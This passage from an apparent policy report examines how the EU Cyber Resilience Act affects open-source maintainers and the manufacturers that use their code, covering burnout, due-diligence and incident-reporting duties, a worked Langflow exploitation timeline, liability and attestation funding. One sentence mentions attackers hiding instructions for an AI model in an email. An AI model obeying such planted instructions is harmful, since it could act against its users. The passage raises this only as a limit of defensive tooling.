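Some projects already do what regulators and customers ask. Lawson points to a Linux Foundation case study of three projects that meet CRA obligations in practice: Yocto, which developers use to build custom versions of Linux; Zephyr, an operating system for small devices; and the Civil Infrastructure Platform, an industrial version of Linux. Device makers depend on all three. Of the 28 stewards in Lawson's survey, 61% had a policy for handling security reports. Compliance is easiest for projects with that sort of support.

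Others refuse, as Depierre did when he rejected the role of unpaid supplier. Nick Wellnhofer's refusal had more practical effect. He was the volunteer who maintained libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files. Security researchers usually expect a maintainer to keep a flaw secret and fix it by an agreed date. In 2025 Wellnhofer announced that he would stop doing this and would treat security flaws like any other bug, handling them in public and when he had time. They had taken him several hours of unpaid work every week, and he did not think a volunteer could keep that up.

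curl reached a milder version of the same policy from the opposite direction. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and it keeps only the serious ones private. Over 90% of reports in recent years fell below that line. Stenberg admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, but he hopes that outsiders will help with the assessment. He describes the change as a survival tactic. The project now also limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, and curl's disclosure policy asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words.

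Closing the bounty was curl's most drastic step. Google and HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, also suspended some of their own channels for reports, according to Liu and colleagues. Projects are restricting other kinds of contribution too. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 73% said they were likely to tighten automated checks on contributions and 71% to close suspicious ones without review. Only 39% were likely to demand proof of identity or an endorsement from a trusted member. The researchers worry that such restrictions will also keep out newcomers who would have become the next maintainers. On a mailing list for open-source mentors, one participant wrote that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout.

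A few maintainers stop altogether. Ingress NGINX directs web traffic to applications on Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across large numbers of servers. It has had no security patches since March 2026, according to *Open Source Maintainer Burnout*, a blog post on roamingpigs.pages.dev that attributes the problem to exhaustion. When the Kubernetes project announced the software's retirement, it explained that for years only one or two people had worked on it, in their evenings and weekends. The software lacked maintainers even though Kubernetes has a large foundation behind it. At a workshop in Prague this autumn, OpenSSF (2026) discussed what companies should do about components whose maintainers have gone, and reported that there were "no easy answers".

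## What companies that use open-source components must do

Under the CRA, a manufacturer is responsible for the security of every component in its product, including components whose maintainers have stopped work. Manufacturers are usually better able than volunteers to take on that responsibility, but they often know much less about the code because other people wrote most of it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) sets out manufacturers' duties in Articles 13 and 14. Article 14, on reporting attacks, has applied since 11 September 2026. Article 13, on making products secure and keeping them secure, applies from 11 December 2027. Breaking either can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that only runs open-source software on its own servers is not a manufacturer, so neither article applies to it.

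### Checking a component first

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to "exercise due diligence" when they use third-party components, so that those components do not make the product insecure. This expressly includes open-source components that nobody has placed on the market. Recital 34 suggests looking for a CE mark, checking whether the component gets regular security updates, searching public databases for known flaws, or running security tests. How thorough the checks should be depends on how much risk the component poses.

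Langflow shows how these checks can give conflicting results. It is an open-source program, now made by IBM, for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen, according to KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026), an article on a German AI site. It is updated often, with version 1.11.5 released in late August 2026 and version 1.13.0 by the end of October. But by late August, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had six Langflow flaws on its list of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), a security company's alert, describes attempts to exploit a seventh from 275 internet addresses in less than two weeks.

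The act does not forbid a manufacturer from using a component with that history. The manufacturer could put Langflow behind a login, block access from the internet and switch off the features it does not need, then explain these choices in the risk assessment that authorities can ask to see. A component with no recorded flaws is not necessarily safer, because it may be unexamined.

Manufacturers will have little time to learn what authorities consider enough to comply. Technical standards are supposed to spell out the act's requirements, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission's draft timetable schedules the last of the general standards for 30 October 2027, six weeks before Article 13 applies.

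### Five years of fixes

A manufacturer must handle flaws in its product, including the components, for as long as it expects people to use the product. Article 13(8) sets a minimum of five years unless the expected use is shorter. A program that goes on sale in December 2027 will therefore usually need security fixes until at least December 2032. Each update must stay available for at least ten years.

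Few open-source projects promise anything like this. On 28 October 2026, IBM published a bulletin about four flaws in Langflow, two of which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could be exploited without an account. The flaws affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Version 1.13.0 fixed them, and IBM offered no workaround for earlier versions. A manufacturer that had built the newest version into a product in August therefore had to upgrade two months later or write its own patch.

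A new version usually adds features along with the fix, and those features can have legal consequences. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a security update may count as a substantial modification if it creates risks that the manufacturer had not assessed, for example by opening a new external interface. The law then treats the product as new. If the original went on sale before December 2027, such an update after that date could bring the product under the full rules for the first time. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to prefer small patches for old versions, but many projects don't produce them.

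Article 13(10) lets a software company that has released substantially modified versions fix only the latest one, as long as customers can move to it for free and without paying to change their equipment. This suits a program on an ordinary computer better than a device in a factory. Harald Fischer of Balena, which manages connected devices, says in Lawson's report that such devices often need seven to ten years of security support. The duty to report attacks continues after the support period and has no end date.

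### Passing flaws and fixes upstream

Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and fix it in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share that too. Volunteer maintainers could benefit a lot from this rule, since companies have often patched their own copies without reporting the flaw. The act does not require volunteers to accept the patch or to reply.

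Hundreds of products may contain the same library, so its maintainers could also receive many identical reports under the rule. The Commission's final guidance reduces this risk. According to Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers need not report a flaw if they can confirm that the maintainers already know about it, and they should follow the project's own reporting procedure. This exemption works well for flaws in a public database. Maintainers who keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix can expect more duplicates, because manufacturers can only find out whether the maintainers know by asking them.

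The guidance also lifts the duty to warn maintainers about flaws if a component has no maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions and fixes. The second exemption is reasonable when the manufacturer's copy has changed so much that the flaw exists only there. But many flaws predate the split, so the original still has them. Even then, a company that develops its own copy of the volunteers' code and never returns to the project has no duty to warn them.

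### The Langflow attack, hour by hour

Attackers began exploiting Langflow in earnest in 2025. Langflow lets users write their own blocks in Python and checks the code before accepting it. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could send code to the checking function without logging in, and the check ran parts of that code. *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2025) credits the security firm Horizon3.ai with discovering the flaw.

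The Langflow flaw became public in early April 2025, after a fix was available. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the official record of the flaw. Weeks later, attackers were using it to add servers to Flodrix, a network of hijacked computers, as SecurityWeek's *Recent Langflow Vulnerability Exploited by Flodrix Botnet* reports.

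Suppose a fictional firm in Munich had built Langflow 1.2 into a program that hotels install on their own servers to answer guests' messages, and that the current reporting rules had already applied.

| Time | What happens | What Article 14 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | A hotel complains that its server is flooding a website with traffic | Nothing yet |
| Monday 14:00 | An engineer finds that a stranger sent code to Langflow's checking function and installed a program | The 24-hour and 72-hour periods begin |
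| Monday 18:00 | The firm tells all its hotels to block outside access to the server | A warning to affected users |
| Monday 20:00 | The firm sends an early warning to the authorities | Due by Tuesday 14:00 |
| Wednesday | Engineers learn that Langflow 1.3.0 fixes the flaw | Nothing new |
| Thursday 10:00 | The firm sends a full notification | Due by Thursday 14:00 |
| Wednesday of the next week | The firm releases its program with Langflow 1.3.0 | Nothing new |
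| Friday of the next week | The firm sends its final report | Due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |

The first deadline depends on when the firm became aware of the attack. At nine o'clock it had only a complaint about traffic, which could have had many causes. By two it had reliable evidence that someone had exploited its product. European data-protection regulators treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain it has happened, and a similar test probably applies here. Regulators would be unlikely to sympathise with a firm that put off looking at the server until Friday.

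For the early warning, a company only has to state that it is dealing with a reportable event and name the EU countries where the product is available, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The full notification describes the flaw and the attack in general terms and lists what the company has done and what customers can do. The final report adds the severity and effects of the flaw, details of the fix, and anything the company knows about the attacker.

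The 14-day deadline is harder to work out than the deadlines set in hours. The period starts when "a corrective or mitigating measure is available", and the firm's advice to block outside access might already count as a mitigating measure. In that case the final report is due two weeks after Monday evening. A cautious firm would use the earlier date, as this one did. But if the update took a month, the firm would have to submit its final report before the update was ready.

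The firm makes its security decisions in Germany, so it reports once, through the EU platform, to the German national response team. That team forwards the report to the other countries concerned. According to ENISA's instructions, only the person who started a draft can see it, so a colleague who takes over has to begin again. The platform also bases the 72-hour deadline on the time of the early warning instead of when the firm became aware of the problem. In this example, it would show the full notification as overdue on Wednesday evening, eighteen hours too soon. If the platform is down, the firm has to wait until it is back up to submit the report.

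Authorities cannot fine small firms for missing the 24-hour deadline. Under Article 17(4), sending a report does not by itself increase anyone's liability.

### What others would owe

The people who contributed code to Langflow would have no obligations. IBM would already have to report the attack if it sold a product containing Langflow and attackers had exploited the flaw in that product. IBM is probably also the steward of the free version. If so, it will also have to report exploited flaws from December 2027, because its engineers develop the software.

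Other manufacturers that had built the same version into their products would not have to report the attack on the Munich firm. The Commission's guidance requires a manufacturer to report a flaw in a component only if attackers have exploited it in that manufacturer's own product. This spares the authorities hundreds of reports of the same flaw, but they may not learn which other products are open to the same attack.

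Whether a manufacturer must report an attack also depends on when it discovers it. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on a different Langflow flaw on 1 September. A manufacturer that found such an attack on its own product on 5 September never had to report it, but one that first learned of it on 15 September had to report it within 24 hours. *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) described further attempts in October, when the duty was in force. The public may not know for some time how many reports such attacks produce, because ENISA's first trends report is not due until September 2028.

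The CRA would have made no difference to many of the victims in 2025. Trend Micro, the security company that investigated the Flodrix attacks, concluded that the attackers started by collecting the addresses of Langflow servers open to the internet. Many of the owners had probably installed the free program themselves, so they had no manufacturer to warn them or send an update. Their protection depended on noticing that version 1.3.0 was out.

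### When the fix depends on a volunteer

The Munich firm was lucky that a fix existed. Now suppose its program also uses the three volunteers' library to load AI models, and attackers are the first to discover the flaw in how the library reads malformed files.

The firm becomes aware of the attack at noon on a Friday. By late evening its engineers have traced the attack to the library, and on Saturday morning the firm sends its early warning. One engineer writes a patch that stops the attack, but she cannot tell whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the library or whether her change will break a model format that some hotel uses. One of the volunteers could probably answer both questions in an hour, so she emails all three. One is on holiday, another has a newborn, and the third reads the message on Sunday night.

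The firm can still meet its deadlines if he doesn't reply until then. The full notification, due at noon on Monday, has to contain only the information the firm has. The final report is not due until after a fix or workaround is available. The act requires the firm to fix flaws without delay but doesn't set a number of days. The firm may also ship its own patch, but it cannot easily replace the judgement of someone who knows the library.

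Everyone else who uses the library depends on the volunteer even more, because they remain exposed until he checks the patch, decides which versions are affected and publishes a release. The library has two million downloads a month, so he can expect messages from other companies as well, each with its own deadline. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) tells projects to expect this, and states that the manufacturer is responsible but may contact the project for information and help. The act does not make the manufacturer pay for that help.

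Firms already have to warn the authorities of a flaw within 24 hours, but they don't have to tell the component's maintainer until December 2027, when Article 13 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act takes effect. A sensible firm would contact the maintainer anyway, to get their opinion of the patch.

If the volunteer hears of an attack first, he may tell his national response team, but he cannot warn the manufacturers because he doesn't know who they are. Under Article 13(25) of the act, authorities may collect software bills of materials for a category of product to assess how much Europe depends on particular components. But the group that coordinates the authorities would receive only anonymised totals, so the volunteer might one day learn how many products contain his library but not who sells them.

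### How ready companies are

Lawson analyses the most detailed evidence on manufacturers' readiness, a web survey that Linux Foundation Research and OpenSSF carried out in January 2026. The organisers recruited the 843 respondents from the Linux Foundation's subscribers, partner communities and social media. Almost half worked in information technology and 46% lived in Europe.

Of these people, 42% had no familiarity with the CRA and another 24% were only slightly familiar with it. The combined 66% compares with 62% of a sample of 685 a year earlier. A difference of that size could arise by chance even between two random samples, so awareness may not have fallen. But it didn't improve, even though a deadline for manufacturers was approaching. Awareness may well be lower in the software industry as a whole, since people who follow the Linux Foundation probably hear more about the act than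 other developers do.

The questions for manufacturers went to between 194 and 219 people. When a component has a vulnerability, 51% usually rely on the open-source project to release a fix. Another 23% patch the component themselves, 9% replace it and 5% use a supported commercial version. Lawson calls the 51% passive and suggests they have no relationship with the project and do not follow its health.

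Half of the manufacturers surveyed usually wait for the project to release a security fix. These companies may still have reported the flaw or helped test the fix, and an official release is often better than a hurried private patch. Only 11% of manufacturers said they did not monitor the security of their components at all, while 34% assessed it regularly and 47% relied on published updates or community reports. But the companies that wait depend on someone upstream doing the work. If that person had stopped handling security reports, as some maintainers have, these companies would have to change their usual method.

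Plans to share fixes are even less certain. When asked whether they would contribute security fixes once the CRA applied, 19% of manufacturers said they already did, 22% said they would, 20% had no such plan, and 39% did not know. A company that never writes fixes has nothing to share, but one that patches its own copies and keeps the patches private will be breaking Article 13(6) from December 2027, unless it has stopped relying on the original project. Only 41% expected to comply with the whole act by then.

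Small companies have the most compliance work and the fewest people to do it. Among small and medium-sized companies, 62% said more than three quarters of their products relied on open-source software, compared with 35% of larger companies. Nearly half of the small manufacturers planned to raise prices to cover compliance costs.

People who have no duties under the act are also confused. Among non-commercial developers, 61% were unsure whether the act affected them, 22% were worried but would carry on for now, and 6% were thinking of contributing less or stopping. That 6% is only six or seven of the 109 respondents. But 59% said that clear information would reassure them, and manufacturers could make things clearer by not sending volunteers forms meant for suppliers.

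### What private copies cost

A company that does not want to wait for maintainers can keep a private fork, its own copy of a project with changes it does not send back. Lawson reports that organisations maintain 86 private forks on average. At 60 hours per fork for each release and $50 an hour, maintaining them costs $258,000 per release cycle.

These figures come from a separate 2025 survey on the return on contributing to open source, which had 236 respondents in its breakdown by size. Spending varied widely around the average. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees spent about 147 hours per release cycle, or $7,350, while those with more than 5,000 spent 11,152 hours, or $557,600. The dollar figures use the median hourly rate that developers around the world reported in a Stack Overflow survey, so the cost for a company in Munich or San Francisco is probably higher.

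Lawson calls private forks a workaround for the CRA, but the 2025 figures do not show why companies keep them. A company may want a feature that the project rejected, or need to support a chip that nobody else uses. The estimate also leaves out the work of sending fixes upstream instead. An engineer has to explain each fix, adapt it to the current version and answer the maintainers' questions, and a maintainer has to review it.

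Still, companies are usually better off sending security fixes upstream. Once the project accepts a fix, the company no longer has to reapply it to every new version. The CRA adds to the work of keeping a private copy, because the company must maintain it for the whole support period and deal with flaws that outsiders find in the original but have never tested against the copy.

### Compensation for damage

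Fines under the CRA go to the state, but people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. Unlike the 1985 rules it replaces, it expressly treats software as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

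Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the three volunteers cannot face a claim under the directive. Under Recital 15, a manufacturer that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for damage the software causes, but the people who published the software cannot.

A manufacturer might use the volunteers' library in a heating controller. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the library to switch off the heating during a frost, and a family's pipes burst, the family can claim from the manufacturer. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, and a contract term that excludes its liability to the family has no effect. It also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the flaw appeared after the sale, if the cause was a missing security update that it could have supplied.

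The CRA could help the family win. Under Article 10 of the directive, a court must presume a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the family suffered, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. From December 2027, those requirements could include the CRA's, so a company that never checked the library would risk being fined and making the family's case easier to prove.

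The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may choose not to allow it. This defence should become less convincing as AI scanners find old flaws cheaply, because a claimant's lawyer could run one on the open-source library and show the court the result.

Many victims of software attacks cannot claim compensation under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of data not used for work. In the Langflow example, the hotels could not use the directive to recover lost business, and guests could not claim merely because their details had leaked. Both would have to rely on contracts, data-protection law or ordinary national law.

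Companies that publish free software are in a less certain position, because the directive has no category like the CRA's steward. It covers open-source software supplied for a price or, under a test much like the CRA's, in exchange for personal data. Ultralytics charges for one licence and gives the same code away under another. A court would have to decide whether the free edition is part of a commercial activity, and the Commission's guidance on the CRA would not settle this.

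The volunteers' disclaimer still matters if the heating company, after paying the family, looks for someone to share the cost. The company accepted the library "as is", so a claim against the volunteers for breach of contract would probably fail.

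## Attestations and funding for security work

The "as is" clause protects the three volunteers from most claims, but companies can still send them questions. Every manufacturer that builds their library into a product must check it first, and asking the maintainers looks like the quickest way to do that. In January 2022 a Fortune 500 company emailed Daniel Stenberg of curl a list of questions about a flaw in Log4j, a logging library, and wanted answers within 24 hours. curl did not use Log4j, and Stenberg had no contract with the company. He offered to answer once it bought support.

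### One answer or 500

Suppose that 500 companies sell products containing the volunteers' library, and each sends a questionnaire that takes two hours to answer. Answering them all would take 1,000 hours, or about 83 weeks at the volunteers' twelve hours a week, with no time left for fixes. If the volunteers instead spent ten hours writing one public answer and an hour a month updating it, they would spend 22 hours in the first year. Some companies would still write, and if one in ten sent a further question that took half an hour to answer, the total would rise to 47 hours.

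The volunteers have no duty to reply, so they could also ignore all 500 questionnaires. Each company would then have to inspect the same public code separately. A public answer saves both sides time only if companies accept it. A company whose auditor insists on its own form gains little from a page on the volunteers' website.

### What Article 25 allows

An attestation is a claim one party makes to another. In a guest post for OpenSSF (2026), Eddie Knight compares it to telling someone you are married. You can say so, show a marriage certificate, or let the other person look up the certificate in a public register. Each option gives them more reason to believe you than the last, but the extra evidence is useless to someone who already trusts you or doesn't care. Software attestations also range from a sentence on a web page to a signed record that a computer can check.

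The European Union's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) allows, but does not require, the Commission to set up voluntary attestation programmes under the CRA. Developers, users or other third parties could then assess open-source software against some or all of the act's requirements, to help manufacturers with their due diligence. The article does not specify who would verify an attestation or how much weight an authority would have to give it.

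Under Recital 21, the Commission can either adopt a delegated act, which is a legal act that fills in the details of a law, or request a scheme under the EU's existing cybersecurity certification rules. Manufacturers, users, public administrations and the people who write the code should all be able to start or pay for an attestation. A company could therefore commission an assessment of the volunteers' library without asking them for anything beyond the public code.

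*Can security attestations deliver on their promise to simplify due diligence*, a conference talk by Tobie Langel, describes the programme as an open-source counterpart to the CE mark. Langel considers it necessary because hundreds of thousands of widely used JavaScript and Rust packages have no steward. In the thread *Kicking off the CRA Attestations project* on the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group's mailing list, he suggests that most projects should assess themselves, as makers of ordinary products do, but against somewhat lower requirements, and repeat the assessment for each major version. A manufacturer would still have to do its own checks, since the Cyber Resilience Act treats a component's CE mark as only one of several things to look at.

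### The case for tiered attestations

The working group set out its position in April 2026 in *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026). The statement compares repeated compliance requests to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with traffic until it stops responding. A standard form would let maintainers answer once, and authorities could read the same document. The group wants several levels, with a free basic one as the default. Projects could choose the level that suits their interests and capacity, and stopping at the basic level would not count as failing to comply.

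The group also hopes that attestations will bring in money. Companies already have to spend money on due diligence, and part of that budget could go to the people who know the code. The FreeBSD Foundation, which supports the FreeBSD operating system, offered a completed attestation on an earlier US government form to companies that became partners by contributing at least $10,000. FreeBSD's supporters inside those companies could justify the payment to their finance departments as a compliance cost. Some of the companies the foundation consulted were already donors, so the offer may have protected existing income more than it attracted new money.

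The volunteers will find it hard to use one attestation both to reduce questions and to raise money. If they publish it, all 500 companies can use it without paying. If they sell it to each company separately, the companies that do not buy it will keep sending questionnaires.

In October 2025 Jordan Maris, a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative (OSI), proposed a compromise on the same mailing list. Felix quotes the proposal in a reply in *Kicking off the CRA Attestations project*. A steward would announce that it needs, for example, €1,000 a month to provide an attestation, and companies would pledge €50 a month each. If 20 companies pledged, the attestation would become public. Otherwise only paying companies would receive it, and those that had not pledged would pay €100.

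Each company would have to guess whether the others will reach the target. A pledge costs €50 a month whether they do or not. Not pledging costs nothing if they reach it and €100 if they don't, so a company that needs the attestation saves money by not pledging whenever it thinks the others are more likely than not to succeed. The plan would therefore work best for a component with 25 known users, each of which can see that its own pledge matters, because with 500 users most would expect somebody else to pay.

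Felix thought the price should cover improving the software as well as checking it. At €50 an hour, €1,000 a month would pay for about five hours of work a week, a useful addition to the volunteers' twelve.

Greg Wallace, who worked at the FreeBSD Foundation when it made its offer, wants to charge more than the cost. He compares open-source projects to fisheries and would charge manufacturers a fee based on their turnover. He cites an estimate by Harvard researchers that widely used open-source software would cost $4.15 billion to write once, but $8.8 trillion if every company that uses it had to replace it. The larger figure measures what companies save, and few would pay close to that much while the code itself is free.

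Other participants in the discussion expected paid attestations to favour established projects, because a new project that charged from the start might never attract users. Martin von Willebrand would keep the requirements low and let projects attest to good practices they already follow, such as public version history and code review. Langel replied that nobody will pay much for a statement about things anyone can see.

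### The case against signed statements

In *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* (January 2026), Madalin Neag, who advises OpenSSF on EU policy, opposes asking projects or stewards for attestations. He argues that legislators deliberately placed the CRA's duties on companies that sell products, and that a signed statement would gradually move some of the risk back to the people who write the code. Even a voluntary statement can end up in a contract or an audit, and a maintainer has no control over how the company uses the software.

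In the heating controller example, suppose a volunteer had signed a statement that two people review every change to the library, but the change that caused the pipes to burst went in on a holiday weekend without a second reviewer. After paying for the damage, the manufacturer could argue that it had relied on a false statement. The claim might fail, but it would be stronger than one based on an "as is" licence alone, and the volunteer would need a lawyer to answer it.

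*Aligning on Machine-Readable Signals as the Foundation for Due Diligence* (Neag, May 2026), which also appears in OpenSSF's *Global Cyber Policy*, mentions settlements between the US Department of Justice and companies whose cybersecurity certifications were inaccurate. Because these were businesses, their experience is a limited guide to what would happen to an unpaid maintainer. It is a better warning for foundations that sell attestations.

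His January article also warns of "pay-to-comply" schemes, in which a project or foundation provides attestations only to companies that pay it. Such schemes could divide open-source software into funded projects that are certified and unfunded ones that are presumed unreliable, regardless of the quality of the code. Stewards would also have a reason to look after paying members first. The working group's free basic level partly answers this objection. But a purchasing department choosing between a component with the highest level and one with the lowest will probably prefer the one with the highest, even if the rules warn against drawing conclusions from the difference.

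Attestations also go out of date. An attestation for the version of Langflow that was current in late August 2026 would have needed replacing within about two months, when IBM disclosed four flaws that affected that version. This is a strong argument against attesting that a particular version is secure. It is a weaker argument against attesting to how a project works, such as who handles vulnerability reports, because that may stay true for years.

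The organisations on each side have an interest in the outcome. Foundations in the working group could earn money from attestations, while OpenSSF develops several of the tools Neag recommends instead. Both sides agree that attestations must be voluntary and that manufacturers remain responsible for their products. They disagree mainly about whether a person should vouch for a project and whether anyone should charge for attestations.

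### Forms meant for suppliers

The US experience supports some of Neag's concerns. The US cybersecurity agency CISA designed its Secure Software Development Attestation Form for companies that sell proprietary software to the federal government. The signer confirms that the company follows certain security practices. Others then suggested using the form for open-source projects, often against its instructions.

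Neag reports that open-source communities almost universally rejected the form. Developers who worked for different companies did not want to vouch for another company's product, and foundations could not vouch for code they did not control. He adds that signed forms did not measurably improve security. The foundations that refused may well have been right about their own projects. The FreeBSD Foundation was an exception, and its staff concluded that the project already did what the form asked.

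EN 40000-1-2, a draft European standard on how manufacturers should manage cybersecurity over a product's life, could produce a similar problem. Annex B of the draft that Neag examined contained a sample agreement between a manufacturer and its suppliers, covering support periods, audit rights and documentation, among other things. The draft described the sample as "mainly applicable in a business-to-business context", which Neag considers too vague. A purchasing department might send it to the maintainers of every component in the company's product.

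The sample also contained tables that made the supplier responsible for some tasks, including checking reported vulnerabilities. Neag calls this "phantom liability" because a maintainer might be listed as responsible in a document they never signed.

The table in the agreement cannot bind volunteers who have not agreed to it, so they face little legal danger if they ignore it. The danger is greater if one of them signs to be helpful. The licence disclaims all promises, but the signed agreement would add new ones, perhaps including five years of fixes and an office audit, even though the volunteers have no offices. It would be safer to reply with a link to the project's public security policy and, if anyone in the project wants the work, a price for a support contract.

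The standard is still a draft. The European Commission was completing its third assessment of the text in June, according to the minutes of its *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026). Following the standard does not give a company a presumption of compliance with the CRA until the EU cites the finished version in its Official Journal, according to QIMA's *Navigating EU Cybersecurity Compliance for Connected Products*.

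### Records that computers can check

Neag proposes instead that projects publish security information in formats that software can read, which he calls machine-readable signals. Companies would collect this information automatically and judge it themselves. Under his proposal, projects would offer transparency, which means describing how a project works, but not assurance, which means promising a result.

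The heating company could use such signals to check the volunteers' library, starting with its software bill of materials (SBOM) in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. A program can compare the components listed in the SBOM with public databases of flaws every night. If a component has a reported flaw, the volunteers can publish a short record in the VEX format stating whether the flaw affects their library. Without that record, 500 companies might each investigate a flaw in a function that the library never calls.

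Signed build records help the company check where a file came from. A server that turns source code into an installable package can sign a record of the code version and build steps it used. SLSA, a set of standards, defines levels of protection for this process, and Sigstore provides tools for signing files and checking signatures. Trail of Bits' *ecosystem security* describes how the firm helped the Python Package Index add signed records, which the index calls digital attestations. If an attacker steals a volunteer's password and uploads a malicious version from another computer, a missing or unexpected record can expose the attack. The records don't reveal dangerous mistakes in the volunteers' own code, because the server signs those builds too.

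Neag does not object to this kind of attestation, because a build server records what it did and nobody promises that the software is safe. Some of the confusion in the debate comes from using "attestation" for both a signed form and a signed build record.

OpenSSF Scorecard is a program that checks a project's public repository for security practices, such as having other people review changes and giving automated tools only the permissions they need, and scores each practice out of ten. Any company can run it without contacting the maintainers. The Open Source Project Security (OSPS) Baseline lists security requirements at three levels, with higher levels for larger projects. The lowest level requires two-factor login for people with access to sensitive parts of the project.

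The Linux Foundation's *Taking Stock of the State of European Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Compliance* describes the Baseline as "a starting point for security attestation". It could serve both sides of the dispute, since the working group could adopt the Baseline's three levels as its tiers, and Neag could accept a file in which each project records the requirements it meets. Many entries would still rely on a person's statement, because no program can check whether a volunteer reads the security mailbox.

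Many projects do not use the existing tools that, according to Neag, already provide most of the information companies need for due diligence. Lawson found that even widely used projects rarely sign their releases. Neag's examples of good practice include K3s and Argo, which have more support than a project run by three volunteers because they belong to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Companies also need help using the information. When the EU agency ENISA surveyed organisations about SBOMs, they mainly asked for guidance, and ENISA is now planning a reference design.

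These tools have another weakness with AI software, because they depend on somebody recognising a flaw. A company that relied on an automated scan could have missed the disputed job interface in Ray. A signed record for a file of model weights can show who published the file, but not how the model behaves when an attacker hides instructions in an email.

### Paying for a promise

A company that has to fix its product for five years also needs to know whether anyone will still maintain the component in year four, which it can't learn by scanning a repository. In another talk, *CRA security attestations in practice*, Langel divides attestations into three layers according to what companies would pay for. Public information about a project has little commercial value because code-hosting sites can collect it cheaply. Private information, such as how long a project takes to fix flaws that are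 still secret, could be worth something to members of a foundation. He expects companies to pay most for a commitment to maintain the component and the smaller components it depends on.

Langel recognises that volunteers should not make such a commitment personally, and suggests that small professional groups of maintainers could look after several related projects and sign the contracts as an organisation. This is close to an ordinary support business and would probably suit the three volunteers better than selling signed statements. If one of them had a baby, a colleague could take over. But the group would have to charge enough to employ that colleague, and companies could still use the library without paying.

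The rules on commercial activity allow this as long as the group publishes every fix for everyone and charges only for advice and guaranteed response times.

It is less clear how a steward could share its income. In *CPANSec comments to Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act*, Nilsen asked whether a steward that sells attestations may donate part of the proceeds to the maintainer, and what happens if the donations become substantial. CPANSec works on the security of Perl's package archive, where individuals maintain many of the packages. Grants do not make a project commercial, but a payment that rises with every sale looks less like a grant. A maintainer would want a clear answer about such donations before accepting a large one.

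### Waiting for the Commission

The Commission ordered a study on voluntary attestations from Null Point Studio, which Æva Black founded in 2025. Black previously led CISA's work on open-source security, according to a speaker profile from the open-source conference FOSDEM, *Æva Black* (2026). Black also leads the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group's work on attestations, according to Langel's *CRA security attestations in practice*. The Commission therefore chose an expert who knows both governments and open-source communities but is also helping to design attestations. The Eclipse Foundation's *Cyber Resilience Attestations*, a project on Article 25, is preparing recommendations and may add templates.

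In June 2026 the Commission told its expert group that it expected the final report shortly and would then decide on next steps. As of early December, neither the report nor a draft act appears to be public. Manufacturers' due diligence duties begin in December 2027, and a delegated act needs time after the Commission adopts it because the European Parliament and the Council can object. Companies preparing for that date cannot yet plan around an official attestation.

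A future act may also have to deal with companies that make money by attesting to other people's software. On the mailing list, Maris predicted that firms would appear that pester developers for information, write an attestation and keep the payment, and he wanted to limit who may issue one. Article 25 makes a strict limit difficult because it expressly allows third parties to assess the software. The Commission could still require outside assessors to work from public information or to pay maintainers for their time.

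### Who pays for the work

Selling attestations is one of several ways to pay for security work, and the others already exist or are further along.

| Source of money | Who pays | What it pays for | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation fees, as Maris proposed | Manufacturers | An attestation, and perhaps the work behind it | €1,000 a month in his example |
| OpenJS Foundation's revenue sharing | Customers who buy commercial support | Support and maintenance of JavaScript projects | Depends on sales |
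| Alpha-Omega | Technology companies | Security staff and projects, mostly through foundations | $5 million at its launch in 2022 |
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | The German government | Agreed pieces of work on important software | €875,000 for OpenJS and €1 million for the GNOME desktop in 2023 |
| Open Source Maintenance Instrument | The EU | Upkeep of essential components | Part of €2 billion over seven years |

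The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts Node.js and other JavaScript projects, runs the Ecosystem Sustainability Program. A project approves a company that sells commercial support for its software, and the company shares the revenue. Langel recommends the program as a model for attestations because projects can earn money without having a foundation as their steward. But a company has to expect a profit from supporting the software, which is more likely for a large program with paying users than for a small library used inside other products.

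Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that Microsoft and Google funded at its launch, committed $300,000 to security work on Node.js in 2022. It later paid for a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, whose work also helps the many AI projects that publish packages on the Python index. The Sovereign Tech Agency instead contracts with projects for specific work, as it did when GNOME's developers improved encryption and accessibility. Grants and contracts can both fund work that no customer is paying for, but the money usually stops when they end.

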